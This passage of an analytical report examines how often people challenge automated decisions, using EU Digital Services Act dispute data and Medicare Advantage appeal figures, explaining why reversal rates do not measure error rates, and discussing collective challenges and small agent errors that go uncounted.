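Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. The European Commission reports that platforms lost 52% of closed cases in the first half of the year.

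Part of this gap may come from cases in which nobody reviewed the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions the centre made in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform hadn't sent the disputed material, so the centre found for the user by default. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including the default decisions raises the platforms' loss rate to 88%, but only the 59% figure is evidence of how well they had applied their rules.

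| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People with suspended accounts were the least likely to get a real review, even though they had the most to lose. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from users frustrated by default decisions.

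Their frustration is understandable, because platforms don't have to follow any of these decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, the German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ultimately treated the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and less than 7% against Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that it is useful, but the Meta figures suggest it has little influence over that company.

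An operator could treat Ben the same way by refusing to hand over the trace. A reviewer might then decide in his favour by default, but he would still have no seat unless the operator or the airline had to act on the decision.

### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorization for some treatments, which means that a doctor has to get the insurer's approval first. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the numbers that insurers must send to the government:

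| Step | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers decided on a request | 52.8 million | |
| They denied all or part of it | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| The patient or doctor appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| The insurer reversed all or part of the denial | About 380,000 | 80.7% |

About 3.6 million denials stood without an appeal. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health.

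KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These averages aren't directly comparable with the older figures because they leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they don't show that appeals became less successful. They also don't show how many people appealed, because insurers didn't have to publish that number.

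The data don't show how many denials came from software, though KFF thinks AI and other technology probably help explain why insurers typically answer within about a day. Patients may also struggle to find out what role software played. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, UnitedHealth responded to a lawsuit over its algorithm by calling it an advisory tool for human decision-makers and trying to limit what the plaintiffs could learn about it.

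Patients have more reason to appeal than most people affected by an agent. Their health may depend on the result, they know about the denial, and their doctor can appeal for them. If they still appeal only about one denial in nine, it seems unlikely that many people would challenge an agent over a small fee or a changed calendar entry.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Digital Services Act offers to "a self-graded error rate". But it covers only challenged decisions, which may be very different from unchallenged ones.

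Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions. People appeal 100 of them, the organisation reverses 80, and every review is correct. Of the appealed decisions, 80 were wrong and 20 were right, but we don't know how many of the other 900 were wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

More generally, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, then:

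*a* × *r* ≤ error rate ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

This gives a range of 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and roughly 3% to 97% for TikTok's 259 million actions. The true figure is probably not near the upper end, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some people with strong cases may not know they can appeal, and the published figures can't show how many.

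The reversal rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Suppose two organisations each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. One has a long form, so only 25 people appeal, and 20 of them are right. The other has a simple button, which 300 people use, and 90 of them are right. The first organisation has a reversal rate of 80% and leaves 80 mistakes in place. The second has a rate of 30% and leaves 10. A falling reversal rate could therefore mean that the appeal procedure is improving.

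Real figures follow this pattern only loosely. In KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. But for certain hospital outpatient services, they appealed only 6.6% and won even less often, at 22.2%. The original decisions were presumably also stronger for some services than for others.

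Even the lower limit holds only if every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document. Freiesleben and colleagues would call such a denial epistemically correct if the insurer's information at the time justified it, although the patient still had to wait for treatment. Reviewers can also reject valid challenges, particularly when an organisation reviews its own decisions, and then the number of reversals understates the number of mistakes.

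Lawsuits are an extreme case of the same selection problem. Challengers won 102 of the 120 finished cases that Stewart collected, but those cases were too heavily selected to show much about how many automated decisions are unlawful.

An organisation can estimate its error rate much better by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If the rates in the 1,000-decision example held on a much larger scale, and reviewers found 40 mistakes in a sample of 400 unchallenged decisions, the error rate would be about 8% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%, give or take three percentage points. An operator could do this for an agent's cancellations or payments, as long as it keeps the traces.

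### Why people don't challenge decisions

In Sarah Myers West's early survey of 519 social media users, summarised by Lyons and colleagues, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some in the second group didn't know how to appeal, and others didn't expect a reply. Nearly half of the 475 people in these two groups had appealed, a far higher share than TikTok's figures suggest, so the survey probably attracted people who cared unusually strongly about what had happened to them. It is better evidence of people's reasons than of how often they appeal.

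Some people never get to decide whether to challenge an automated decision. In another paper, Lyons and colleagues cite AI Now Institute research which found that some US state governments didn't tell people a decision had been made, explained it badly, or didn't say how to appeal. Those people could sue, but this takes money, time and knowledge of their rights.

The Digital Services Act removed some of these barriers by requiring notice and a free way to complain, but others remain. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to provide evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. In US health insurance, KFF says appeals can be complicated and slow, and in its earlier research a quarter of insured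 adults had trouble understanding some of their insurer's terms.

Platforms may suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, 1.5 million of them at YouTube. These suspensions might keep the queue short for people with a real problem, but they might also deter some of them from complaining. YouTube's low reversal rate could reflect many hopeless complaints, accurate first decisions, or reviewers who are reluctant to change them.

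People who expect no useful answer to a challenge are sometimes being realistic. Fewer than 7% of users got what they wanted from Meta through User Rights, and someone who knew that might sensibly decide not to file. But pessimism would be a mistake for many Medicare Advantage patients, since four in five appeals succeed at least partly. Patients who haven't appealed may have weaker cases, so their chances could be lower, but probably not so low that most of them shouldn't try.

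### Appeals that need less effort

One way to help people challenge decisions is to make the next step of an appeal automatic. In the US, if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves have no automatic outside review. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace.

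According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review denials more carefully when they know an outsider will check them. This is plausible and fits the results of one company, Centene, which reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54% in the marketplace and no more than 48% in Medicaid. But the patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from automatic outside review.

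Before deciding a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms corrected themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.

Both methods would suit disputes about agents. If Ben could reply to a cancellation notice with "I still need this seat to get home", the operator might correct the mistake within minutes. If the operator refused, the harness could automatically send the action record to an independent reviewer, so Ben wouldn't have to make his case again.

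### What people achieve by acting together

A person can win a challenge to an automated decision without changing the system that made it. In Arkansas, an algorithm determined the hours of home care that disabled and older people received through Medicaid, and nearly half of the recipients faced substantial cuts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, which studied 43 public disputes over AI, reports that the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the algorithm or changes to it. The state eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and public outcry.

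Collective pressure can also work quickly. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' exam grades, then withdrew it the same year after students protested. The harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Without such an alternative, even a large, visible campaign may achieve little.

Comparing many people's results can also show that a problem is systematic. Stewart describes a US case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The federal employment regulator showed the pattern by comparing applicants and reached a $365,000 settlement.

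But acting together doesn't guarantee a result. In Idaho, a formula cut some people's care budgets, and they couldn't examine it because the state called it a trade secret. They argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to object, and in 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system. By 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state still hadn't fully replaced it.

We can't estimate from the study how often collective challenges succeed, because its researchers looked for well-documented disputes, using search terms such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and probably missed challenges that failed quietly. The study is better evidence of what helps a challenge succeed, such as harm that people can trace to a particular organisation and a court or regulator that can enforce a decision.

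Individuals sometimes win a challenge on their own when responsibility is clear. A customer got compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot gave them wrong information about a fare, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Operators may be tempted to make the same argument about agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they also take actions.

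### Small mistakes that nobody adds up

An agent's mistakes could be much harder to challenge collectively than those of a bad exam algorithm. Suppose an agent adds an unwanted £4 seat upgrade to 100,000 bookings, costing customers £400,000 in total. Many won't notice the charge, and few will spend half an hour trying to get £4 back. Those who do complain may contact different airlines, each of which sees only a handful of cases that seem unrelated.

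This resembles the dispute over Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* attributes the lack of a resolution partly to the alleged discrimination being spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, with Workday as an intermediary. The study recommends shared records of harm and reporting tools that help people connect their cases. A useful report about an agent would include the type of action and the harness, so that a passenger like Ben could find out whether the same agent had cancelled other people's seats.

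Official counts of challenges would leave out some mistakes that people fix informally. If Ana notices the £4 charge and tells the agent to cancel the upgrade, she has corrected an error without filing a challenge. This is often the best outcome for her, but the operator should still record the correction, because it may be the only sign of a wider problem.

People who don't use the agent have fewer chances to fix things this way. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the bookings of 1,000 people like Ben. If 30% of them find out in time, half of those learn whom to contact, and that half complains as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, the operator will receive about 17 challenges. Even if it upholds all of them, about 983 people will get no remedy.
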